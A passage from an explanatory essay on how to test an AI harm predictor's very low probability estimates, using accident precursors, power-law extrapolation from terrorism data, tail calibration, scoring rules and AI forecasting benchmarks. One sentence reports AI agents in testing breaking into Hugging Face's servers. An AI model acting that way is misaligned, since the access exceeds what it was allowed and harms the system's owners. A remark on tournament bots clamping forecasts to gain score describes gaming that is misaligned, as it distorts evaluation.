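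The benchmark may be the more relevant proxy for a trained attacker, though, who already has the manual skill and may only be missing a piece of knowledge. The tester should therefore link each proxy to a particular kind of attacker as well as to a stage. The service may appear harmless in a trial with beginners and still be dangerous when a few experts use it. Both results also come from 2025 models, and the same forecasters expected LLMs to help novices more in later trials, with a median success rate of 11% by 2030.

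### Precursors of nuclear accidents

For decades, nuclear regulators have used early events to estimate the probability of rare accidents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a program that looks for accident precursors, which are failures or other events at a reactor that could have contributed to core damage. If a backup generator turns out to be broken, for example, engineers set it to "failed" in a model of the plant's safety systems and calculate the probability that enough of the remaining systems would also fail for the core to be damaged. The event counts as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

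The regulator gets several precursors even in years without accidents, and can see which kinds of equipment recur in them. The sum of their conditional probabilities also roughly measures how close the industry came to an accident that year, though a fault is counted twice if two precursors involve it.

A tester could treat plots the same way. Five plots that used the service's answers, each with a 2% chance of killing 1,000 people, would add up to 0.1 expected attacks, which matches the predictor's harm estimates. If investigators found 20 such plots, the total would be 0.4, and the estimates would look too low by a factor of four.

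But engineers can test how often each of a reactor's pumps fails, while nobody can run such tests on whether people would stop a plot or its planners would make mistakes. A company that wanted to defend its predictor after finding the 20 plots could say that each had only a 0.5% chance of succeeding, which would bring the total back to 0.1.

### The link remains untested

A confirmed proxy forecast supports the predictor's estimate of how often the proxy event happens, but doesn't test its estimate of how likely that event is to lead to the harm. For example, two predictors might both forecast five plots a year, but one gives each plot a 2% chance of killing 1,000 people and the other gives it 0.02%. If there are five plots, both get the same excellent score, although their estimates of the harm differ by a factor of 100.

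A tester could check the link by counting how many plots lead to such an attack. By the rule of three, supporting an upper bound of 2% on the link requires 150 plots without one. At five plots a year, this takes 30 years, as long as it would take to test an expected 0.1 attacks a year by waiting for attacks. The proxy therefore speeds up only the check on how often plots occur.

Dividing the link between the proxy and the harm into shorter links helps more. Suppose 20% of plots lead to an attempted attack, and 10% of attempts kill at least 1,000 people. Ten years would provide about 50 plots and ten attempts, enough to estimate the first percentage as between about 10% and 34%. The tester would need 30 attempts without a catastrophe to support an upper bound of 10% on the second, which would take another 20 years. Smaller attacks may provide some evidence about the second percentage, since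 they show how the number of deaths varies between attempts.

Forecasters who accurately predict one stage can still disagree widely about the risk of the final harm. Parry and colleagues identified the 15 forecasters who had done best on questions about the laboratory trial. Before seeing the results, these forecasters gave a median estimate of 0.18% for the outbreak risk, not far below the whole group's 0.3%. But the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, a more than seventyfold difference.

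Their estimates moved much closer together after the results came out. But by then they had also seen one another's forecasts, and people can converge on a wrong number.

Some predictions concern the link between proxy events and the harm but can be checked only after an attack. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), written for Harvard's Belfer Center, contains nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack may occur. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that a very large attack would probably involve either an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, or a poorly safeguarded model that its developer controls. An attack through a well-safeguarded service would be evidence against this view.

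Writing down such predictions in advance is useful because almost any explanation can seem obvious after an attack. A tester could ask the predictor for its own predictions of who the attacker will be, what help the AI system will give and which safeguard will fail. If an attack then happened in a way the predictor had rated nearly impossible, its links for that path would deserve much less trust. But one attack is only one case, and a predictor could correctly describe how an attack would happen while badly underestimating its probability.

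The predictor has to supply the links itself for every request, so the tester needs to know how good it is at conditional forecasts in general. The Forecasting Research Institute found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions, which is not encouraging, but the models it tested are now old, and a newer predictor might do better.

The tester can check how well the predictor estimates conditional probabilities by asking questions unrelated to attacks, such as whether a company will replace its chief executive if its share price falls by a fifth. The tester scores only the questions whose condition comes true and annuls the rest. If each condition has a 10% chance, 1,000 questions will yield about 100 that the tester can score. Simulated cases would avoid most of this waste. Testing conditional probabilities as low as 2% would take many more questions, since the event would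 occur in only about two of 100 scored cases.

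## Reasoning from smaller harms to larger ones

Attacks that kill 10 people are much more common than attacks that kill 1,000. If the same causes produce both, a tester can learn about the large attacks by counting the small ones. In a September 2026 Financial Times column, Tim Harford describes this as an advantage of the AIRO dashboard, whose forecasts cover harms from a thousand deaths to the loss of a tenth of the world's population. But AIRO's lowest step is already as high as the service's severity threshold, so the service's tester has to start with smaller harms.

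For every request, the predictor gives separate probabilities that the answer will contribute to an attack that kills at least 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 people. The four harm predicates are nested and differ only in the severity threshold. The tester compares the estimates at the low thresholds with the record, which contains attacks of that size, and then checks whether the estimates at the high thresholds continue the pattern.

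Suppose the estimates for a year's answered requests add up to 5 attacks that kill at least 10 people, 0.2 that kill at least 100, and 0.000001 that kill at least 1,000. We could test the first figure with a few years of records and the second with a few decades. The third is too low to test, but it looks odd compared with the others. Going from 10 deaths to 100 divides the expected number of attacks by 25, while going from 100 to 1,000 divides it by 200,000. Unless there is a reason for such a sharp drop, such as a physical limit on the damage, the predictor is probably underestimating the probability of the largest attacks.

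### The power law

Adult heights vary little, and nobody is three times as tall as the average person. Deaths in attacks have a *heavy-tailed* distribution, which means that the probability of extreme values falls slowly enough for one event to be many times larger than any before it. The simplest heavy-tailed pattern is the *power law*. If X is the number of deaths in an attack that reaches some minimum size m, then

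- P(X ≥ x) = (x/m)^(−a)

The exponent a determines how quickly attacks become rarer as the number of deaths rises. Every tenfold increase in deaths divides the probability by 10^a, which is about 25 when a is 1.4 and about 16 when a is 1.2. An attack that has reached 10 deaths has the following probabilities of reaching the higher thresholds.

| Deaths | Exponent 1.4 | Exponent 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
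| 100 | 0.040 | 0.063 |
| 1,000 | 0.0016 | 0.0040 |
| 10,000 | 0.00006 | 0.00025 |

The small difference in the exponent changes the last probability fourfold. The error grows with the difference in size between the attacks the tester can count and the catastrophic ones.

To estimate the exponent from n attacks, the tester divides n by the sum of ln(x/m), where x is the number of people each attack killed and m is the minimum number of deaths for an attack to be counted. If m is 10 and five attacks kill 11, 13, 17, 24 and 60 people, the exponent is 1.41. If the last attack had killed 120 people instead of 60, the exponent would be 1.18, and the estimated chance of reaching 10,000 deaths would be almost five times as high.

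The standard error of the estimated exponent a is roughly a/√n for n attacks, so an estimate of 1.4 from 20 attacks has a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 2.0. The chance that an attack with 10 deaths reaches 1,000 could then be anywhere from 1 in 40 to 1 in 10,000. With data on 1,000 attacks, that range narrows to about a factor of two, provided that the power law holds.

### An attack as large as 11 September 2001

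Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used this kind of reasoning to assess how surprising the 2001 attack on New York was. They removed that attack, which killed 2,749 people, from a database of 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007, and used the remaining attacks to estimate the probability of one that size. The largest remaining event was a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007, which killed about 500.

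A simple version of the calculation uses the 994 attacks that killed at least 10 people and an exponent of 1.4. (Clauset and Woodard report 2.4, because they describe the probability of each exact death toll instead of the probability of reaching it.)

- 994 × (2,749/10)^(−1.4) ≈ 0.38 expected attacks
- 1 − e^(−0.38) ≈ 32% chance of at least one

The estimate depends on where the power law starts. A power law that starts at one death gives only 18%, but it also implies that 4% of deadly attacks kill at least 10 people, when the true share was 7.5%.

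For their main results, Clauset and Woodard drew 10,000 random samples from the record and fitted a power law to each. They also tried two other curves, which fall faster at very large sizes, because statistical tests couldn't determine which of the three described the data best.

| Curve | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, starting at 10 deaths | 30% | 20% to 41% |
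| Power law, starting point estimated | 35% | 18% to 67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12% to 27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6% to 17% |

They concluded that an attack of this size was not a statistical outlier. When they estimated the starting point, it was 4 or 5 deaths in 15% of the samples, and the exponent in those samples averaged about 1.2. So even with a record of thousands of attacks, there is some doubt about whether the exponent is 1.4 or 1.2.

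Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of another such attack between 2012 and 2021. The three curves gave 19% to 46% with 2,000 deadly attacks a year, which was about the level of 2007. They gave 4% to 12% with 400 attacks a year and 64% to 94% with 10,000. The number of attacks mattered more than the choice of curve. A decade without an attack of that size would be weak evidence against any of the curves, because they gave such a decade a probability of 54% to 81% at 2,000 attacks a year.

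The tester can apply the same exponent to the service, whose harm estimates imply 0.1 attacks a year with at least 1,000 deaths. At an exponent of 1.4, that rate implies about 63 attacks a year with at least 10 deaths, but the database records only about 25 such attacks a year worldwide. Either the predictor's estimates are too high, or attackers with AI help would kill far more people per attack than past attackers did. The second is possible, but the predictor should have to justify it.

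### Disagreement about the tail

The journal published six replies, each titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2013). Reich and Porter (2013) fitted a more flexible curve, the generalized Pareto distribution, which includes the power law as a special case. When they used all attacks with more than 10 deaths, the estimated chance of an attack as large as the one in New York was 9%. The estimate fell to 1% when they used only attacks with more than 50 deaths, and to nearly zero with a minimum of 100.

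Reich and Porter defend the higher minimum with a weather example. In the southern United States, ordinary thunderstorms produce most heavy rain, but tropical storms produce most of the extremes, so a record of thunderstorms is little help in predicting the most extreme rainfall. They likewise doubt that all 853 attacks with more than 10 deaths are comparable to the one in New York.

Mohler (2013) found a similar problem in attacks with explosives. A single power law gave a 37% chance that one of them would be as large as the New York attack, but it fitted the deadliest 40 or 50 attacks poorly. When he allowed the exponent to change at 80 deaths, the chance fell to about 4%. He also asked whether an attack with knives or firearms could ever kill 10,000 people. If it couldn't, a power law with no upper limit would be wrong for those weapons.

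Clauset and Woodard (2013) reply in their *Rejoinder* that flexible curves can fit chance patterns in the data, especially as the minimum rises and the sample shrinks. Only 33 attacks killed more than 100 people. They prefer the power law partly because other researchers have proposed mechanisms that would produce it, though they accept that nobody has established which, if any, is correct. They add that statisticians have no clear way to compare curves fitted to samples of different sizes.

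A tester should hesitate to use a curve that assigns a near-zero probability to an attack that happened. Reich and Porter could answer that the New York attack came from a different process than the others. But then no one could have predicted it from smaller attacks, and the next attack of that size may not be predictable from them either.

The intervals around the estimates may also be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested Clauset and Woodard's method on simulated data for which they knew the true probability. In two of six set-ups, the 90% intervals contained it only 64% and 71% of the time.

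Gill (2013) objects that the record leaves out attacks that the planners cancelled or the authorities stopped, and that terrorism changed a great deal over the 40 years. White (2013) uses the assassinations of American presidents to show the danger of projecting such a record forward. No president had been assassinated by 1864, so a forecaster relying only on history would have predicted none for the next 40 years. Assassins then killed three of the ten presidents who served between 1865 and 1901. A forecaster relying on that period would have predicted five more assassinations in the twentieth century, but there was only one. Schoenberg (2013) adds that people can react to a forecast in ways that make it come true or keep it from coming true.

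Estimates for a single well-studied event range from almost zero to 35% when the more flexible curves are included. This kind of extrapolation can show that a predictor's estimate for large attacks is thousands of times too high or too low given its estimates for small ones, but it can't show that the estimate is correct to within a factor of three.

### Tail calibration

The four severity thresholds give a rough outline of a full forecast, which would assign a probability to every possible death toll. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) defines what it means for such a forecast to be reliable about extreme outcomes. A forecast can pass the usual calibration checks and still be unreliable about extreme outcomes, because ordinary outcomes dominate those checks.

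Let Y be the number of deaths that result from a request, t a high threshold, and F(t) the forecast probability that Y is at most t. *Tail calibration* has two parts.

- Occurrence: P(Y > t) / E[1 − F(t)] → 1
- Severity: P(Z ≤ u | Y > t) → u for every u between 0 and 1, where Z = (F(Y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

The arrows mean "approaches as t rises toward the largest possible value", and E is the average over all forecasts. The occurrence condition compares how often outcomes exceed the threshold with the forecast frequency. The severity condition applies only to outcomes above the threshold and compares how far they exceed it with the forecast amounts.

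Z is the share of above-threshold outcomes that the predictor predicted would be smaller than the actual one. Suppose the predictor uses an exponent of 1.4 above 10 deaths, and an attack kills 40 people. Then Z is 1 − 4^(−1.4), or about 0.86, meaning the predictor put about 86% of attacks above the threshold at fewer than 40 deaths. Over many attacks, the values of Z should spread evenly between 0 and 1.

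Suppose the harm estimates imply that, over several years, 20 attacks will each kill more than 10 people, and investigators find 22. The occurrence ratio is 1.1, so the predictor got the number of attacks about right. About two of the 22 attacks should have a Z above 0.9. If ten do, the predictor badly underestimates how deadly attacks can be.

Neither condition is enough on its own. A predictor that makes every probability above the threshold a hundred times too small can still meet the severity condition, because the relative sizes of those probabilities don't change. Allen and colleagues construct a "misinformed forecaster" that predicts the right number of extreme outcomes on average but has no information about which cases will produce them. When an extreme outcome occurs, this forecaster underestimates its size.

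The paper also defines a stronger version, in which both conditions must hold among cases that received the same forecast. This version is closer to what the service needs, but it requires far more data.

Allen and colleagues developed separate checks because, according to a result they cite and extend, no proper scoring rule can reliably distinguish the true distribution from a forecast with the wrong tail. A forecaster can confine the error to outcomes so rare that it barely affects the average score.

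The definition describes a limit that no record can reach. The checks have been tried on European rainfall, where data are plentiful. A tester could calculate the occurrence ratio (the number of attacks above a threshold divided by the number the predictor expected) at 10, 20, 50 and perhaps 100 deaths, and see whether it stays near 1. If it rises from 1 to 2 to 5, the predictor's tail is probably too thin, and its estimates at 1,000 deaths are likely to be even worse. But if only two or three attacks exceed the highest threshold, a ratio of 5 could be due to chance.

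### The forecaster's dilemma

After a disaster, people look up what forecasters had said about it. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public of the L'Aquila earthquake, which had killed 309 people. The scientists were later acquitted. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains that judging forecasts only by the disasters that happened gives the wrong result, because a forecaster can then do well by always predicting disaster.

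Lerch and colleagues demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated outcomes. An "ideal" forecaster knew everything about each outcome that anyone could know in advance, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to each of the ideal forecaster's predictions. Over all outcomes, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the ideal forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. Over only the largest 5% of outcomes, it was 2.12 for the ideal forecaster and 1.61 for the extremist, so the extremist appeared to be better.

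Sorting forecasts by what happened can make a good predictor look bad, even when it isn't being compared with a rival. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that this sorting biases the evaluation. Extreme events will seem to have been worse than forecast even if the forecaster is calibrated.

Suppose the company runs a second predictor in the background that gives every request a 1% chance of contributing to an attack. An attack occurs, and investigators trace it to an answer that the main predictor had rated at one in 2 million. The second predictor does much better on that request, with a logarithmic score of 4.6 compared with 14.5 for the main predictor (lower is better). But the second predictor's estimates add up to 100,000 expected attacks that year. Over all 10 million requests, its total score is about 100,000, compared with about 15 for the main predictor.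 If the company switched to the second predictor because of the attack, the service would refuse every request.

The tester should instead choose cases by their forecasts, not their outcomes. For example, the tester could take all the requests rated between one in 2 million and one in a million, whether or not an attack followed, and compare the number of attacks with the number expected. Investigators should still study the request that led to the attack to find out what the predictor missed, but its score alone shouldn't decide which predictor is better.

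A tester who cares most about large attacks can give them more weight without rewarding exaggeration. Let pₖ be the estimated probability of at least k deaths, and let eₖ be 1 if the attack reaches k deaths and 0 otherwise. A weighted Brier score for one request is then

- Σ wₖ(pₖ − eₖ)²

The sum covers 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 deaths, and the tester fixes the weights wₖ in advance. Every request gets a score, including those that lead to no harm, so stating its true belief is still the predictor's best strategy. It would no longer be the best strategy if the tester multiplied an ordinary score by a larger weight after a deadly attack. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the ideal forecaster ranked first again when scores were weighted by threshold.

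The weights don't add evidence, though, and Lerch and colleagues found that the ordinary logarithmic score often detected wrong forecasts as well as the weighted scores did, or better. The tester can therefore start with the logarithmic score on all requests, then use the weighted version to see where the errors are.

### Cyberattacks and biological attacks

Extrapolation works best when small and large harms come from the same process and the small ones are common. Small cyber harms are common, though they may not come from the same process as large ones. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime for 2025, about twice the 2022 figure. Researchers can also study AI-related incidents. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

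In the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the median expert expected losses reported to the FBI for 2026 to reach $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. A harm predictor could answer the same question every year and get a score soon afterwards. But to estimate the exponent, the tester needs the loss from each incident, because the same annual total of $25 billion could come from millions of small frauds or a few enormous attacks.

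The mechanism may change as harms get larger. Experts on the panel expected deception, such as deepfakes and personalized messages, to drive much of the growth in losses. Shutting down a country's power grid requires different skills and involves different targets. A good forecast of fraud would therefore be weak evidence that the predictor can forecast attacks on a grid. Incidents in which attackers briefly disrupt a power station would be more relevant.

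Most of those incidents kill nobody, so the thresholds for cyber harm should be in dollars or in hours of lost service. Converting these losses into deaths would again require choosing an exchange rate.

There are few small biological attacks from which to estimate the chance of large ones. Clauset and Woodard found that chemical and biological attacks were rare at every size. Their method gave these weapons a 2.3% chance of producing an attack as large as the one in New York over the 40 years, with an interval from 0% to 8.5%. An exponent of 1.4 estimated from only four attacks would have a standard error of 0.7. The chance of going from 10 deaths to 1,000 differs by a factor of about 600 between an exponent one standard error below that estimate and an exponent one standard error above it.

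Data on more small biological attacks might not help much in estimating the probability of large ones. Unlike the damage from a bomb, a contagious disease can keep spreading from the first victims to people the attacker never came near. A failed attack that makes three people ill may be prepared in much the same way as a successful one but be far smaller. For these attacks, the tester has to rely more on proxy events from the preparation stage.

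The panel's question about an AI-driven event that causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage has a similar weakness. The median superforecaster gave it a 70% chance by 2050, compared with the experts' 62% and the general public's 35%. Both experts and superforecasters thought that the event, if it happens, is equally likely to come before or after the end of 2035, so the question may resolve fairly soon. But they most often expected cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure to cause it, and ranked deliberate use of AI as a weapon lower, alongside transport accidents. A "yes" would therefore probably be better evidence about unreliable software than about the attacks that worry the service's company.

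The experts don't seem to think of a catastrophe as a larger version of such an event. A power law that fits both their 62% and their 2% for the death of a tenth of humanity would need an exponent of about 0.2. With an exponent of 1.4, the probability of that many deaths would be less than one in a billion, rather than 2%.

### Scenarios and underwriting

Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to estimate harms that have no smaller version. They are concerned about what they call the Lucretius problem, the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. Their method, dark speculation, combines scenario writing with insurance underwriting. One team writes detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, and a separate team of underwriters estimates the probability of each and the damage it would do. The teams then repeat the exercise, and decision-makers use the combined results.

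American insurers already do part of this under a federal terrorism-insurance program, which requires them to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. One attack in the 2024 exercise was a radiological car bomb in Atlanta, and the instructions gave the street corner, time of day and wind direction. An insurer can use these details to look up which nearby buildings and workers it covers.

The underlying model comes from insurance. If N is the number of catastrophes in a period and Zᵢ is the loss from each, the total loss is

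- X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

A power law fitted to past attacks describes losses only from kinds of events that have already happened. Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that have occurred, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Writing scenarios moves events from the third group to the second, so people can at least estimate them.

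For the service, the tester could add the two kinds of estimate. Suppose extrapolation from smaller attacks gives a request a 0.3 in a million chance of contributing to an attack that kills 1,000 people. The scenario team then describes another path to such an attack, one without smaller precedents, and the underwriters estimate its probability at 1.1 in a million. If the paths don't overlap, the total is 1.4 in a million and the service should refuse the request. If the predictor's estimate is only 0.3 in a million, it may cover only the kinds of attack in the record.

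Carpenter and colleagues argue that, under reasonable assumptions about costs, their process produces more complete and better calibrated estimates than history alone. This result is about their mathematical model and depends on underwriters being able to judge events they have never seen. Detail can also make a story seem more probable than it is, even though each added detail makes the exact sequence less likely. They therefore want the underwriters to be independent of the writers. They expect the exercise to lower some fears and raise others, because a vague danger may look much less probable once someone has to spell out each step. The tester could give the same scenario to several underwriting teams without letting them confer. If the teams' estimates range from 0.01 to 10 in a million, averaging them would hide how little anyone knows about that scenario.

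## Scoring the predictor on questions that resolve

The predictor that estimates harm for the service can also answer thousands of questions about outbreaks, explosions and power failures, and most of those questions will resolve within months. Its answers can then be scored, whereas nobody can score an underwriter's estimate for an attack that has never happened. If events the predictor rates at 0.5% happen about 0.5% of the time, that supports its low estimates, at least on questions of that kind.

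### Choosing the questions

The tester needs questions about events that probably won't happen, in fields close to the harms the company fears. Most forecasting questions make a poor test because their writers prefer events that could go either way. The tester could instead ask whether a chemical release will force more than 10,000 people in a given country to leave their homes this quarter, or whether a cyberattack will close a given hospital network for a week. The tester can use past records to find events that happen in roughly one of 200 cases, and can vary the place, month and size to get many questions from one template.

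Some questions should include a warning sign that a good forecaster would notice, such as a hospital network having just dismissed its security staff. Without such questions, the predictor could score well just by looking up base rates.

The choice of field matters because skill varies between subjects. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested six language models without web search on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Claude Opus 4.1 had an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.10 on geopolitics and 0.21 on sports. The geopolitics figure comes from only 34 questions, but the differences between subjects were generally much larger than the differences between the Claude models.

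### Estimates before outcomes

The tester freezes one version of the predictor, asks it every question, and gives the time-stamped estimates to an outside body before any of the events could happen. If the predictor's answers vary from run to run, the tester decides in advance how many runs to average.

Using questions that have already resolved would be much quicker, but the predictor may know the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this can happen. A model's training data can extend past its official cutoff date. A search limited to pages from before 2020 returned articles on American electoral procedure for "jan 6", a date that had no special link with politics until 2021. Even the choice of question can reveal the answer. If someone in 2025 asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100, and the question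 has already resolved, the answer must be "no", because she would have turned 100 in 2026.

Questions about past events are especially misleading for testing predictions of rare ones. People often write these questions from news articles, and the news mostly covers things that happened. Paleka and colleagues cite a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand. A set full of such questions contains too many rare events that came true, so a well-calibrated predictor would seem to underestimate their probability.

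### Groups by powers of ten

A standard calibration table sorts forecasts into ten groups, from 0–10% up to 90–100%. Estimates of 5% and one in a million then fall into the same group, and the 5% estimates account for nearly all the events in it. The tester should instead group the low estimates by powers of ten.

| Group | Typical estimate | Questions needed to expect 10 events |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 5% | 200 |
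| 0.1% to 1% | 0.5% | 2,000 |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.05% | 20,000 |
| 0.001% to 0.01% | 0.005% | 200,000 |
| Near the refusal threshold | 0.0001% | 10 million |

A well-funded tester could get enough questions for the first two rows and, with automated question-writing, perhaps the third. The typical estimate in that third row is still 500 times the refusal threshold. The test can therefore show whether the predictor's estimates stay reliable as they fall from 5% to 0.05%, but not whether they stay reliable down to the threshold.

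### Ten expected events

Suppose the predictor gives 2,000 questions an estimate of about 0.5% each. If the estimates are right and the questions are independent, we should expect 10 events. Chance alone will usually make the count differ from 10, so the tester has to decide beforehand which counts to accept.

A reasonable range is 4 to 17. A calibrated predictor has about a 1% chance of getting 3 or fewer and a 1.4% chance of getting 18 or more, so it passes about 98% of the time. Some bad predictors will pass too.

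| True rate | Expected events | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 5 | 73% |
| 0.5% | 10 | 98% |
| 1% | 20 | 30% |
| 1.5% | 30 | under 1% |

The test will almost certainly catch a threefold underestimate, but it will miss a twofold one about 30% of the time. A tester who is mainly worried about underestimates can ignore low counts and fail the predictor at a count of 16 or more. Under this rule, the chance of catching a twofold underestimate rises from 70% to 84%, and a calibrated predictor will fail 5% of the time.

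Even with a count of exactly 10, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0.24% to 0.92%. The tester should publish such an interval for every group, because a reader who sees only "stated 0.5%, observed 0.5%" will think the match is much closer than it is.

A few large mistakes can go unnoticed in a good total here, as they can in the service's quiet years. If the events in ten of the 2,000 questions each really have a 25% chance, they add only 2.5 expected events, and the group will probably still pass. The tester should therefore investigate each event that happened and ask whether a careful forecaster would have given it a much higher probability.

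The tester also has to review every "yes" before counting, because a 1% false-positive rate would add about 20 events to this group and make a perfect predictor fail.

### Clustered questions

The range of 4 to 17 is too narrow if the questions depend on one another. Suppose the 2,000 questions come in 100 sets of 20, each about one country, and the correlation within a set is 0.1. For events this rare, if one happens, each of the others in its set has about a 10% chance instead of 0.5%. The correction for clustering divides 2,000 by 1 + 19 × 0.1, which gives the equivalent of about 690 independent questions. The acceptable range widens to roughly 0 to 20, so the test would often pass a predictor whose estimates were half what they should be.

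The tester can reduce this problem by asking fewer questions about each country and covering more countries. Where questions are still linked, simulation gives a better range than the formula. *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record* describes a simple version for 64 questions about AI, which assumes every forecast is right, draws random outcomes repeatedly, and measures how much the score varies. The tester can do the same but draw the outcomes of linked questions together, so that a simulated war in one country affects all the questions about it.

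Clustering also gives overconfident predictors a better chance of scoring highest. Many questions about American policy in 2025 depended on who would win the 2024 presidential election. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who treated one result as certain had a good chance of beating one who allowed for both. A tester who compares several predictors over one period may therefore pick an overconfident one that guessed right. Repeating the test over separate periods makes this less likely.

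### Comparison with a base-rate forecaster

A predictor that gives 0.5% to every question in the group can pass the count, so the tester should also score a base-rate forecaster that gives each question the past frequency for its type.

A forecaster who only gives the base rate can even look better calibrated than a more informative one. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a papal election with 100 cardinals and a question about each. One forecaster gives every cardinal a 1% chance and is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to five favorites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. Her forecasts are more useful, but they look worse calibrated because one in five of her favorites won instead of one in ten. She does better on the logarithmic score, where lower is better, with a total of about 3.2 compared with 5.6 for the first forecaster.

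Probability estimates need a separate comparison within each power of ten. Paleka and colleagues show that when a question set mixes rare events with questions near 50%, a forecaster who knows nothing about the rare events can get a better average Brier score than one who predicts them perfectly, by being moderately better on the questions near 50%.

Beating the base rate is harder than one might expect. In the test by Li and colleagues, always giving the overall share of "yes" answers as the probability earned a Brier score of 0.216 on the more recent questions. The four Claude models did better, scoring 0.183 to 0.192, but the smaller of two Qwen models did worse than the base rate. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no search engine, so today's forecasting systems should do better.

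### ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup

AI forecasters have improved quickly. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, tests them on events that haven't happened yet. Half of the 500 questions in each round come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a program generates the rest from data such as share prices and conflict records. By July 2026, several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

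The best one, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. By August it scored 76.6 on those questions and the superforecasters scored 75.6, on an index where always answering 50% scores about 50. The institute tested whether Cassi's overall accuracy differed from the superforecasters' and got a p-value of 0.41, so a difference of that size could easily be chance. The institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

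The human forecasts in the comparison are old and come from a small sample. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that they date from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the institute lists the same caveat and plans a new human round for autumn 2026. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, counts 39 superforecasters in the 2024 round and only 57 resolved market questions.

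Dominus also found that forecasters saw the market's price for each question before answering. Repeating that price would score 70.9 on the index. After allowing for the number of comparisons, none of the 527 entries he tested had demonstrably beaten the price, and 442 had done worse. That makes the price a better baseline than 50%. The service's predictor won't have a market price when it judges a request, so the tester should leave prices out of the test questions too.

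In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, in a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants. AIs also finished second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In May of that year, *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a summary of 11 Metaculus analyses, reported that teams of top human forecasters had beaten teams of bots in all four of its direct comparisons, but the latest covered the second quarter of 2025. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, calls the recent tournament successes "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests.

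These results are good evidence that AI systems can forecast ordinary events about as well as skilled people, but they provide hardly any evidence about estimates near one in a million. On ForecastBench's market questions, Cassi's lead over the superforecasters was about 0.005 on the Brier scale. A system that gave 1% to events with a true probability of one in 10,000 would worsen its score on those events by only 0.0001.

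### Calibration below 5%

Published evidence on AI calibration below 5% is thin, and there seems to be none below 1%. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compares models on 1,367 events, and its lowest probability group is 0–10%. In that group, OpenAI's o3 was almost always right and did much better than a weaker model. But a forecaster can be almost always right there whether it gives probabilities of 3% or 0.03%.

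There is not much more data on human forecasters. Metaculus' *Analysis of 20,000 predictions* (2016) includes a group of predictions from 1% to 5% and reports good calibration at low probabilities, but its plot covers only 48 questions. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) describes a study of more than 20,000 horse races in which gamblers did worse, overrating horses with little chance of winning. An AI forecaster that stays close to market prices might copy a bias like this.

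More data may already exist. Dominus reports that about half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. With roughly 3,000 resolved questions, someone could check how accurate AI forecasters are at probabilities between 1% and 5%, though probably not much below 1%.

Some techniques that help in tournaments would be harmful in a guardrail. Metaculus found that 38% of the prize-winning bot makers in autumn 2025 kept their bots' forecasts from going below some minimum. These winners tended to score higher than the rest, probably because a minimum limits the penalty for a confident mistake. But a predictor with a minimum of 1% would put every request at least 10,000 times above the refusal threshold, so the service would refuse them all.

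Recalibration is riskier because its effect is harder to see. A common method multiplies the log-odds of every forecast by a constant that worked well on past questions. If the constant is 1.2, a forecast of 30% becomes 27%, and a tester can check whether that is an improvement using a few thousand ordinary questions. The same constant turns one in a million into about one in 16 million, a change too far outside the range of ordinary questions to check this way. The tester should ask which corrections the company has applied and on what range of probabilities it fitted them.

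### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best evidence on whether accuracy on ordinary questions predicts accuracy on catastrophes comes from human forecasters. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts in four stages over several months. They had incentives to be accurate and to give reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

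By the end, the median expert gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the figures were 12% and about 2%.

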